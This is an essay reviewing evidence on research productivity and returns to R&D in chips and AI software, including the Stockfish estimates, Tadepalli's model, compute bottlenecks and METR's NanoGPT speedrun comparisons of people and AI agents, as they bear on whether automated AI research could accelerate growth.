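Suppose the growth of transistor counts slowed steadily from 35% to 20% a year over a decade while research effort kept growing by 6.8% a year. Research productivity would fall by a factor of about 3.4, and the transistor count would rise about 16-fold. This implies a β of 0.45, so r would have dropped from 5 to about 2.2. The usual shortcut, dividing transistor growth by research growth at the end of the decade (20/6.8), would give 2.9, understating the fall. For r to drop to one, transistor growth would have to slow to about 8% a year within the decade.

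Whether such a slowdown has happened depends on the measure. According to Asterisk, Moore's Law has already stalled by some measures of performance and will soon reach physical limits by others. *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* cites a warning in the industry's technical roadmap that logic circuits are nearing fundamental limits because transistors have a minimum useful size. The essay also repeats an old joke that the number of people predicting the death of Moore's Law doubles every two years. Such predictions have often been premature, but one based on a minimum transistor size is more specific than most.

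The research series ends in 2014, before the chips that run today's AI systems, so it can't show whether r has changed since. Later work doesn't always measure returns independently. For example, the economic model in World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* uses estimates of research returns from earlier studies, including the 2020 article by Bloom and colleagues.

The current price of AI chips would be an imperfect guide to technical progress on its own, because it includes the seller's profit. A shortage can raise that profit and keep computations per dollar from rising, even while engineers improve the chips as fast as before. A fall in profit margins could make progress look faster than it was. A good test would combine price-performance with energy efficiency, manufacturing costs and chip makers' research spending over the same years.

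### How far chips can improve

Researchers have studied the limits on energy efficiency in more detail than the limits on cost. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, estimated how energy-efficient CMOS, the technology used in almost all current processors, could become. They added the energy needed to switch transistors to the energy needed to send signals along the wires between them. Since they were unsure of nearly every quantity, they gave each a range, such as 30 to 3,000 transistor switches per arithmetic operation, and drew values at random from these ranges.

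For calculations with 16-bit numbers, their median estimate of the limit is about 200 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100 chip. They summarise the remaining room for improvement as 50- to 1,000-fold, which covers about one standard deviation on either side of the median. Their model therefore gives roughly a one-in-three chance that the true limit lies outside that range.

A 200-fold improvement is between seven and eight doublings. Computers have become about a quadrillion times as efficient since ENIAC in 1946, which is 50 doublings, or one every 18 to 19 months. At that average pace, computers would reach the median limit in about 12 years.

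AI research could reach it sooner. Suppose energy efficiency responds to research as transistor counts did, and AI supplies the 60% of research inputs that consists of thinking. The total elasticity is then 1 − 0.2 + 0.6, or 1.4. Under Ord's formula for a ceiling, growth accelerates until efficiency reaches about 29% of its limit. That is a 57-fold improvement if the limit is 200 times today's level, or 14-fold if it is 50 times. Growth keeps accelerating until much closer to the ceiling than in the earlier example, where the total elasticity started at 1.1.

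Hardware might keep improving for AI's purposes after its energy efficiency reaches a limit, at least for a while, because computations per dollar could still rise. Ho and colleagues note that energy is only a small part of the cost of computing. If it were 10% of the cost, a 200-fold gain in efficiency would by itself reduce the total by only about a tenth. But if efficiency stopped improving and everything else became much cheaper, the total could still fall almost tenfold, until energy made up nearly all of it.

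Transistors themselves have less room to shrink. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* argues that miniaturisation will probably stop by the time their key dimensions reach 0.7 nanometres, only a few atoms across. Designers could still improve the layout of chips, specialise them for AI or use less precise numbers. Ho and colleagues estimate that the limit on energy efficiency is about 17 times higher for 4-bit calculations than for 16-bit ones, but existing chips already use less energy at lower precision, so some of that gain has already been made.

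A different kind of computer could go further. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that energy efficiency could rise about three-million-fold from today's level before reaching Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that physics requires to erase one bit of information. The estimate assumes that an operation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits. Transistor counts rose by about the same factor between 1971 and 2014. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might allow further gains.

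These are limits on what is possible, and research may not reach them at a reasonable cost. The blog essay *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* presents optical computing as the most promising alternative because one beam of light can carry many signals at once. Its author is pessimistic about superconducting computers, which have larger components and need extreme cold, and expects reversible computing to be useful mainly in space, where energy is expensive and heat is hard to remove. If one of these designs replaced CMOS, r could jump or fall, and the record for silicon would be a poor basis for predicting which. In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI automation, users set the returns to hardware research and the efficiency limit themselves.

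### Whether hardware has increasing returns

A measured r of 5 doesn't mean that hardware has been on the increasing-returns branch. Better chips already help design their successors, as Chan and colleagues note, but people have done most of the research. With β at 0.2, the direct effect of better technology on discovery gives a total elasticity of 0.8.

Better chips may also have increased research by raising sales. Research effort grew about a fifth as fast as transistor counts, so even if better chips caused all of that growth, this would add only 0.2 to the elasticity, for a total between 0.8 and 1. Chips improved at a steady exponential rate because firms kept adding researchers.

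Partial automation could change this. If r is still 5, returns become increasing once AI accounts for more than a fifth of research effort, provided that AI labour grows in proportion to the technology. If thinking makes up 60% of research effort, AI would have to do more than a third of the thinking to reach that point. It would have to do more than five sixths if r has fallen to 2, and even automating all of the thinking would not be enough if r has fallen below about 1.7.

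A rapid expansion of chip research would help show which of these is closest to the truth. Suppose research effort began to grow by 30% a year instead of 6.8%. If λ is 1 and r is still 5, transistor counts should be growing by about 85% a year within five years, up from 34%. If λ is 0.5, they should be growing by about 57% a year by then. If their growth instead stayed at 34% for many years, r would be only about 1.1, too low for automated thinking alone to produce increasing returns.

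## Measured returns in software and AI research

Most central estimates of r for software lie between 0.8 and 2. They are much lower than the estimate of 5 for chips, and close enough to the threshold of one that a different choice of data can move them across it.

### Chess and four other fields

The best record of software progress comes from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Erdil and colleagues converted its gains in playing strength from 2013 to 2024 into savings in computation, so the technology level A doubles when the program needs half the computing time to play equally well. They measured research effort by how many tests of proposed changes the project ran each day.

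Fitting Jones's law to the whole series gave a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of 0.83 (standard error 0.15). That r is little more than one standard error below the threshold of one, so the true value could well be above it. The data suggest that testing matters, since a law in which research effort has no effect on progress fits significantly worse. For the US productivity data behind the r of 0.32, such a law does not fit significantly worse. Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who thinks a growing number of researchers raised US productivity needs reasons other than these data.

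Volunteers may also run more tests when the chess program looks promising, so progress may increase effort as well as result from it. Erdil and colleagues could not correct for this and don't know whether it makes their estimate too high or too low.

For four other fields, they had only one figure for progress in each, the average rate over a decade or so. They counted the people who had published papers on each subject, started with a very wide range of possible values of r (from 0.03 to 37), and used the average rate to narrow it. The resulting median was 1.44 for computer vision, 1.58 for reinforcement learning, 1.08 for linear programming and 3.54 for SAT solvers, programs that work out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once.

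These estimates are weaker than the one for chess. For SAT solvers, Erdil and colleagues inferred the rate of progress from Moore's Law and a remark that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. The median for λ is also above one in all four fields, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of discovery. That is hard to believe if researchers duplicate one another's work at all. A single average rate of progress can considerably narrow the range of plausible values for the ratio of λ to β, but it reveals little about either exponent alone.

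Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of this research, gives the chess estimate the most weight because its data are the best. It adds that some of the other estimates measure the wrong kind of efficiency, since an explosion on fixed hardware depends on how many AI researchers the same chips can run. The computer vision estimate concerns the compute needed to train a system, and the reinforcement learning estimate concerns how much practice a system needs.

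### Estimates for AI research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, starts from these figures and adds a cruder estimate for algorithms in general. Across many families of algorithms, the median gain in efficiency on large problems was 28% a year, while the numbers of programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. These rates suggest an r of 4. But nearly half the families had hardly improved at all, so fields that attract attention for their rapid progress may not be representative.

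Eth and Davidson then adjust the estimates upwards. Improvements made after a model's main training, such as fine-tuning, multiply the gains from better training algorithms, and this might raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities that efficiency measures miss might double it again. Eth and Davidson settle on a range for r of 1 to 4 if hardware keeps growing and 0.5 to 2 if it stops. Both ranges are judgements, and neither factor of two comes from a direct measurement of r.

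In their 2025 essay calling for experiments on these questions, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill applied Erdil and colleagues' method to counts of published papers. Their central estimates range from about 1.2 to 1.9 across computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The highest is for language models, the closest of the three to current AI research.

Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI collects the published estimates and adds two of his own in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. One of the published estimates he includes is 1.2, based on computer vision, from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden.

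| Source | Data | Method | Central r | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Stockfish, 2013–2024 | Jones's law fitted to the full series | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 (95%) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision, 2012–2022 | Wide prior, one average rate | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 (90%) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | Same | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 (90%) |
| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | Same | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 (90%) |
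| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming, 1998–2018 | Same | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 (90%) |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields, hardware growing | Judgement | – | 1–4 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields, hardware fixed | Judgement | – | 0.5–2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | Estimate for simulations | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Wide prior, paper counts | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) |
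| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Same | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 (90%) |
| Tadepalli, efficiency | Four rates of progress, laboratory staff | Ratio of growth rates | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 (95%) |
| Tadepalli, capability | Length of tasks AI can do, laboratory staff | Ratio of growth rates | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 (95%) |

The estimates above one are weaker evidence for increasing returns than their number suggests, because they share data. At least three of these sources rely on the same finding, that the compute needed for a given level of image recognition halved every nine months.

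### Efficiency and capability as separate returns

Most of these estimates treat research effort as a single quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible and doubts that any number of first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

His model divides AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the research output per unit of compute on those tasks. This compute runs the AI researchers and excludes compute for training or experiments.

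Suppose a laboratory has 100 human researchers and the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.5. The table shows its total research effort, measured in researchers, for different levels of capability and amounts of AI labour.

| Tasks AI can do | AI labour equal to 900 researchers | AI labour equal to 9,900 | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 360 | 396 | 400 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 5,500 | 10,000 |
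| 99% | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

When AI can do only half the tasks, extra AI labour adds almost nothing because the tasks left to humans limit overall progress. If AI labour stays fixed at 900 researchers' worth, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% adds nothing, because the same AI labour has to cover more tasks and total effort can't exceed the 1,000 researchers' worth of labour available. Large gains require both more AI labour and a larger share of tasks that AI can do.

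A 1% rise in A raises efficiency by η percent and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ percent. Tadepalli shows that the long-run outcome then depends on two returns:

efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

Growth keeps accelerating only if both exceed one, and the lower of the two determines how strongly it accelerates. The capability formula contains 1 − σ because shrinking the human share raises the ceiling on research more than proportionally. With his value of 0.61 for σ, halving the human share raises the ceiling about sixfold.

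In this model, growth can accelerate without limit even though AI never takes over every task, provided the ceiling on automation rises fast enough as the technology improves. Researchers can measure the speed of automation now, so this possibility is easier to study before full automation arrives.

Tadepalli calculates efficiency returns of 1.07 by dividing the growth rate of efficiency, 92% a year, by the growth rate of staff at leading laboratories, 86% a year (both continuously compounded).

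Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. He excludes the rest because it came from larger training runs, which wouldn't continue on fixed hardware. He assumes that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over the same fraction of the remaining human work, which he estimates at 60%. These figures give capability returns of 3.45.

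The 60% figure depends on 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. If he fits the same curve to tasks that took more than one hour, each doubling automates only 30% of the remaining work, and the capability returns fall to about 1.4. Setting σ to zero instead lowers them by a similar amount, and making both changes lowers them to about 0.5. METR's tasks are also scored automatically and need little outside context, unlike much real research.

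To allow for such uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges. The median for capability returns was 2.01, below his central estimate, because the ranges for σ and for the spread of task lengths extend further down than up. Both capability and efficiency returns exceeded one, as acceleration requires, in 49% of the simulations. Only efficiency returns fell short in 37%, only capability returns in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. He warns against treating the 49% as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on ranges that he chose to cover the published evidence.

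His finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck is more robust. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of simulations, and this doesn't depend on whether either exceeds one. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress also explained 45% of the variation in whether growth accelerated, more than all other inputs together. Growth accelerated in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress, but in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

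A value of 1.07 implies only a weak acceleration. In the model, the growth rate of A rises by about 60% in the long run as cumulative research (after allowing for duplication) grows a thousandfold. The lower return had a median of 0.99 across the simulations, which would reduce the growth rate by 7% over the same range. These two outcomes would be hard to tell apart in practice, but the 95% interval for the lower return runs from 0.44 to 2.21. The growth rate falls by 98% at the bottom of that interval and rises more than 4,000-fold at the top.

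All these results assume that the elasticities stay constant at every level of technology. In the model, long-run acceleration never stops, which rules out the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect. Tadepalli calls the assumption of constant elasticities particularly important for capability. For efficiency, a fall of only about 6% in the returns would end the acceleration.

### Why the ratio of growth rates may not be r

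Tadepalli calculates both returns by dividing one growth rate by another, which is valid only on a balanced growth path. He recognises that such a path wouldn't exist with fixed hardware and a fixed human workforce, unless the lower return is exactly one. He therefore relies on a past period when the workforce was growing and AI did little of the research.

Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year while the number of tests grew by 23%, a ratio about three times the fitted r of 0.83. On a balanced path with that r, efficiency would have grown by only 19% a year. The fitted exponents imply that the program was still making the rapid gains of a young technology. At the average rates observed, its efficiency growth rate should have been falling by about 17% a year.

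The ratio can also be too low for some years after research effort begins to grow faster. This may have lowered Tadepalli's estimates, because staff numbers at AI laboratories have grown especially quickly since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. He also compares staff growth measured mostly since late 2022 with a main efficiency figure that covers only April 2024 to November 2025.

Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research effort grows as fast as A, so the ratio of their growth rates is always one and can't be used to estimate r. The useful evidence is whether A's growth rate is rising. If λ is 0.6 and A is growing by 100% a year, that growth rate rises by about 20% a year when β is 0.4 and falls by about 20% a year when β is 0.8.

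Steady growth makes the ratio of λ to β valid but makes the two exponents hard to estimate separately. In the US productivity data, research and technology rose so closely together that, according to Erdil and colleagues, 67 years of observations are worth only about three for separate estimates. A forecaster needs both exponents to predict the pace of an acceleration.

The measured return also depends on whose research is counted. The table divides Tadepalli's figure for efficiency growth by each of the three measures of research effort that he reports.

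| Measure of research effort | Growth per year, continuously compounded | Implied efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at leading laboratories (his choice) | 86% | 1.07 |
| Laboratory staff and experimental compute combined | 115% | 0.80 |
| Research and engineering staff across the sector | 21% | 4.4 |

Laboratories use ideas from universities and from one another, so counting only their own staff probably overstates the growth of research effort and understates r. Ho and Whitfill therefore expect a wider count to raise their estimates. But a sector-wide count includes many people whose work contributes nothing to the progress in question, and there is no obvious way to decide how much of the sector to include.

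### How fast algorithms improve

The estimates of efficiency progress differ even more than the counts of researchers. Tadepalli combines four of them, giving half the weight to the one in the first row below and a sixth to each of the others. The last column shows the efficiency returns each estimate would imply by itself.

| What the estimate measures | Growth per year, continuously compounded | Implied efficiency returns |
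|---|---|---|
| Compute to run a model at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 117% | 1.36 |
| Compute to train a language model to a fixed performance, 2012–2023 | 99% | 1.15 |
| Compute to train an image-recognition system to a fixed performance | 92% | 1.07 |
| Language-model gains that are the same at every training scale, 2012–2023 | 9% | 0.10 |

The first estimate measures the right kind of efficiency, but Hans Gundlach and colleagues inferred it from the prices of a small set of openly available models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The prices themselves have fallen much faster, between 9-fold and 900-fold a year depending on the benchmark. Raw prices overstate software progress because part of their fall comes from using more compute in training to make models cheaper to run. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could do this only by giving up other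 uses of them.

The last figure comes from a separate 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. Extrapolating to the largest training runs, they accounted for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. This is the product of a 2,700-fold gain from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training and a gain of only about 2.6-fold that applies at every scale.

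The compute saved by an innovation can depend on the scale of training, so past returns overstate the returns to expect during explosive growth on fixed hardware. For example, an innovation might halve the compute needed for a small training run but cut it tenfold for a very large one. As laboratories build larger models, they gain the extra factor of five without any new research, but estimates from historical data count it as a return to research. These gains end when laboratories stop getting more or better chips.

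Eth and Davidson add that each increase in hardware may have made easy discoveries possible at a scale nobody had worked at before. If hardware stayed fixed, researchers would have to keep looking for discoveries at the same scale, and β might rise.

An r of 0.10 would still be too low for a leading laboratory. Such a laboratory already trains at the largest scale, so it keeps the gains that existing innovations provide there, and its researchers can look for new ones that work at that scale. The 9% figure excludes all such discoveries. The right rate for fixed hardware is probably between 9% and the other estimates, but there is little evidence of where.

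Tadepalli's conclusion is sensitive to how he treats the 9% estimate from Gundlach and colleagues. His weighted average of the four rates is 92%. A weighted geometric average would be 71%, which would lower the efficiency returns to 0.83, while dropping the 9% estimate would raise them to 1.26. He chose the ordinary average partly because Gundlach and colleagues reported no margin of error, and he didn't want a borrowed one to affect the estimate's weight. In his simulations, 95% of the efficiency rates fall between 42% and 202%. Rates as low as 9% almost never appear, so the 49% result leaves out the possibility that most past gains depended on growing scale.

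### Compute for experiments

Most of the estimates count people or papers and leave out the compute that researchers used for experiments. If growing compute produced part of the progress, the estimates overstate the researchers' contribution, and r for labour alone is lower than estimated. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex algorithms, so it doesn't regard its own estimates as strong evidence for an explosion driven by software alone.

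Ho and Whitfill tried to include compute as a research input. They estimated that OpenAI's spending on compute grew by 130% a year after late 2022 and its staff by 85%, and that compute accounted for about two thirds of research spending. On these estimates, combined inputs grew by 115% a year. They put efficiency growth at 110% a year, which gives an r of about 0.96.

That value applies when both inputs grow. If experimental compute stays fixed and σ is one, a 1% rise in AI labour raises research effort by only a third of a percent. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide all their estimates by three, which puts every central value below one. Their estimate for language models, for example, falls from 1.89 to 0.63.

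Dividing by three assumes that better software doesn't allow any more experiments. If a 1% rise in A instead makes e percent more useful experiments possible, r is multiplied by 1/3 + 2e/3. The estimate for language models then exceeds one when e is above 0.29, and the estimate for computer vision does when e is above 0.69. The estimate of 0.96 stays below one even if e is one. With σ below one, the conditions would be stricter in the long run. Published evidence on σ is divided, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) got opposite results from two ways of measuring compute.

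Eth and Davidson support the reply that small experiments can stand in for large ones by pointing out that OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. This is good evidence that researchers can extrapolate the performance of an existing design, but weaker evidence that they can find out with little compute which new designs will work at scale. Henry Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. If that holds generally, e is low for the discoveries that matter most.

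Tadepalli's model omits experimental compute. He describes the model as an account of how AI labour could contribute to an explosion, and says it can't show whether a shortage of compute for training or experiments would prevent one. The omission therefore makes his 49% too high as a share of plausible cases, though he doesn't estimate by how much.

### Better researchers and more researchers

Measuring research effort by headcount assumes that all researchers are equally productive. If the average recruit to a fast-growing field is less able or less experienced than the people already there, effort grows more slowly than headcount, and r is higher than it appears. For example, if average productivity at the laboratories had fallen by 10% a year, effort would have grown by 76% instead of 86%, and Tadepalli's efficiency returns would be 1.21. A rise in average productivity would have the opposite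 effect.

If AI systems do the research, returns may depart much further from those measured for human researchers, because developers can improve each AI researcher as well as run more of them. The number of people working on AI has multiplied, but the abilities of the best of them have presumably changed little. Past data therefore contain almost no evidence about what happens when the best researchers become twice as good.

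Eth and Davidson think this is a reason to raise r, because a lab can use more efficient training to build a more capable model instead of a cheaper one. They also point out that early systems might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts. This would make the jump in research effort smaller when AI takes over the research, but it wouldn't by itself lower r.

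Ho and Whitfill are less sure which way the correction goes. Greater intelligence might speed up research far more than adding researchers does, which would raise r. But if the technology being improved is intelligence itself, it has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, so the same research effort would have produced less progress.

Tadepalli counts better work on a task as a gain in efficiency, so he treats an AI system that does the task outstandingly well as equivalent to one that does it adequately at a lower cost. This is more reasonable for a single task than for research as a whole. It still leaves out an explosion driven by AI systems that are better than any person at judging which research to pursue. Ordinary judgement, in any quantity, might not be a substitute for this, so his estimate could be too low.

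With r so close to one, even a small effect of quality could determine whether growth speeds up or slows down. Suppose each 1% gain in A allows 1% more AI researchers and also makes each of them 0.2% more productive. An r of 0.83, the chess estimate, would then be almost enough for constant exponential growth, and an r of 1.07 would accelerate growth as much as an r of 1.28 would without the improvement in quality.

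## What experiments and AI laboratories' records show

Most measured values of r describe research done by people. To find out whether the returns change when AI systems also do research, researchers need records of how laboratories combine their inputs, or experiments that vary those inputs. So far there is only a little evidence of either kind.

### Two readings of the same laboratory data

Whitfill and Wu studied how four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) divided their resources between researchers and compute from 2014 to 2024, using 27 company-years of data. A company that spends efficiently buys more of an input when it gets cheaper, and they use the size of that shift to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution. If the price of compute falls by 1% relative to wages, compute per researcher should rise by σ percent.

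Compute became much cheaper over those years, and compute per researcher rose by more than its price fell. This gave a σ of 2.58. The standard error was 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. With σ that high, AI labour could largely make up for scarce compute, and an r above one would be enough for an explosion with a fixed stock of chips.

Whitfill and Wu then used a different input, the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is what matters if useful experiments have to grow with frontier models. They measured it as research compute divided by the compute used to train that year's models. With this input, they estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18 (or 0.42). A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.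 Growth could then accelerate without limit only if β were negative, in which case it could also do so with a fixed team of human researchers.

The same accounts can support both answers. For example, a hypothetical laboratory keeps its staff and wages constant while compute becomes ten times cheaper, and it makes both its training runs and its experiments a thousand times larger.

| Input counted | Change in price | Change in quantity | Implied σ |
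|---|---|---|---|
| Computations | 10-fold fall | 1,000-fold rise | 3 |
| Near-frontier experiments | 100-fold rise | None | 0 |

Which row is right depends on whether experiments have to grow along with frontier models to stay informative, and more data of the same kind wouldn't settle that.

Whitfill and Wu found that adding training compute to the regression changed σ. That shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right input, so they take it as a sign that the first version is wrong. The second version could also be wrong, and its data are weaker. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. The second version accounts for 98% of the variation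 in the data, but this is partly because training compute appears on both sides of the equation.

An error in the ratio would not affect the estimates of σ if it were the same every year, but an error that changed over time would. If the made-up laboratory's research compute had grown only 100-fold, the two values of σ would be 2 and 0.5. This is a concern because Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to final training runs. That is a ratio of nine to one, 27 times the one Whitfill and Wu used. Different definitions may explain some of the gap.

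The data also end in 2024, and the analysis assumes that AI did none of the research before then, so it can't show whether σ changes when AI does the research.

### People and agents on the same problem

Small public projects are better documented. The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR's *Expenditure Horizon* (2026) uses the contest to compare what people and AI agents achieve for the same money.

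METR interviewed two prolific contributors, who recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together brought a 9.8% improvement. It also asked an AI model to estimate the hours behind every record, and raised those estimates by 58% to match the interviews. Each 1% improvement took about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

That cost stayed about the same while the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, so β was close to zero over this doubling of speed. The contributors said their tools and intuition had improved but the remaining ideas had become scarcer, which are the two forces that make up β. They didn't feel that finding an improvement had become any quicker.

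METR doubts that β would stay near zero over a wider range, and the measurement is rough even over this range. If β were 0.5, the hours needed for each 1% would have risen by only 41%. The AI model estimated that one record took about seven hours, but its contributor remembered 40, so errors in its estimates could easily hide a 41% rise. With λ at 0.6, any β from zero to 0.5 gives an r of 1.2 or more.

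Returns appear to collapse earlier in the contest, at about the nineteenth record. Until then, each 1% gain cost around $200, less than a tenth of the later figure. Most of those early gains used techniques that other people had already invented, so the contributors' hours left out most of the research behind them. The cost rose mainly because the contest ran out of existing ideas to borrow, so fitting Jones's law across the break would wrongly suggest that ideas had suddenly become much harder to find.

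METR then had agents based on six AI models try to improve on the 78th record, which takes about 86 seconds, with up to $10,000 for a single run. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than human researchers only below that budget.

The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. For comparison, METR values all the human work on the contest at about $250,000. The best solution, from Claude Opus 4.8, was about 1.5% faster than the starting record, and GPT-5.5's was about 1% faster. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth roughly 60% of Claude Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's.

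The horizons depend heavily on what METR assumes about the cost of human work.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon, Opus 4.8 | Horizon, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The speedups of 1% and 1.5% don't depend on that assumption, so they are the firmer result.

Several features of the test may have limited the agents' results. The agents had 32 chips available throughout and ran many experiments, which made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a better setup would have cost less but probably wouldn't have found larger gains. The starting record already included some AI-written improvements, and the agents worked without human help. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* adds that METR didn't test three newer models, Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.

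The contest also isn't limited by computing power, the bottleneck that people argue about most. Each of the two contributors used only about $3,000–4,000 of computing, and one told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." A laboratory working on frontier models can't test a change in two minutes, as contestants can.

### Improvements within an agent's reach

An agent that beats people on a small budget and loses on a large one doesn't fit Jones's law well, because the law has a single kind of research effort. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare the agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can't reach the top of the tree. People can reach every apple but pick more slowly. The share of apples left on the tree is

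p e^(−h H − a M) + (1 − p) e^(−h H)

where p is the share within the robot's reach, H and M are the amounts spent on people and machines, and h and a are the rates at which each finds apples.

Suppose that $1,000 of human work finds 1% of the remaining improvements, and that agents can find only 30% of all possible improvements but find those ten times as fast as humans do.

| Money spent | Found by people alone | Found by agents alone | r for agents, as a multiple of r for people |
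|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | 3% | 0.96 |
| $10,000 | 10% | 19% | 0.65 |
| $34,300 | 29% | 29% | 0.14 |
| $68,600 | 50% | 30% | 0.01 |

The agents' expenditure horizon is $34,300. Spending another $34,300 on people yields a further 21% of the improvements, but spending it on agents yields only 1% more. Two agents therefore accomplish less than two researchers, even though one agent may match one researcher.

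The last column uses Cunningham and Shetty's method of converting the share of improvements found into a technology level. This method makes r constant for human work on a problem that no agent has touched. For agents, r starts almost as high and then falls nearly to zero, so an r measured from human research may not apply to AI research on the same problem. The technology level is also not enough to predict what an agent will achieve, because two equally efficient programs can have very different amounts of easy work left.

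In this example, the cheapest plan is to spend about $13,500 on agents and everything after that on people. Human work then continues at the same proportional rate as before. Each new AI model therefore causes a jump in the level of technology, after which the growth rate returns to what it was. Cunningham and Shetty expect the total to look smoother, because new models arrive often and human discoveries open up new work for agents.

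The evidence for the model is mostly informal. The researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent tune the training of a small model for about two days. The agent tried around 700 changes and kept about 20, which together improved training time by 11%. He called the changes real but not groundbreaking. From a very loose reading of such cases, Cunningham and Shetty estimate that an agent contributes the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work before it gets stuck.

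The NanoGPT runs only partly fit the model. METR describes the agents' curves as steep at first and then flat. But the newer AI models kept gaining roughly the same amount from each doubling of their budget, well into the thousands of dollars. Their returns diminished without an obvious ceiling, so the model's assumption of a fixed reach may be too strict.

Each jump could also lead to another, since better algorithms make the next agent more capable. Suppose agents gain one percentage point of reach, and each point gained uncovers improvements that give the next generation another 1.2 points. Each generation then gains more than the one before. If each point leads to only 0.8 more, the gains shrink and add up to five points, including the first. Which case applies depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the agents' current reach. That number can change along the way, which can also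 produce a growth spurt.

The model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments. It also omits people's use of AI to work faster, which may account for most of the gains at present.

### Experiments that would separate the parameters

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill want researchers to run experiments because existing records mix several causes together. In the laboratory data, companies with more compute also had more staff, newer chips and larger models. One of Ho and Whitfill's proposals is to remove those differences by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets, then see how much progress each makes.

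Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomising labour as well. Since that is expensive with human staff, they propose using AI labour, or asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. The table shows the results these tests would give if λ is 0.6 and labour and compute start with equal shares of research spending.

| Change in inputs | Rate of discovery if σ = 0.5 | If σ = 1 | If σ = 2 |
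|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the labour | 1.19 times | 1.23 times | 1.25 times |
| Twice the labour and twice the compute | 1.52 times | 1.52 times | 1.52 times |
| 100 times the labour | 1.5 times | 4.0 times | 7.7 times |

Doubling both inputs measures λ. Doubling labour alone gives a rough idea of labour's share but is little help in estimating σ, because the results for different values of σ differ by only a few percent, and no manager could guess that accurately. With a hundred times the labour, the results differ fivefold. Nobody can hire a hundred times as many people for an experiment, but it is feasible to run a hundred times as many AI agents on a small problem.

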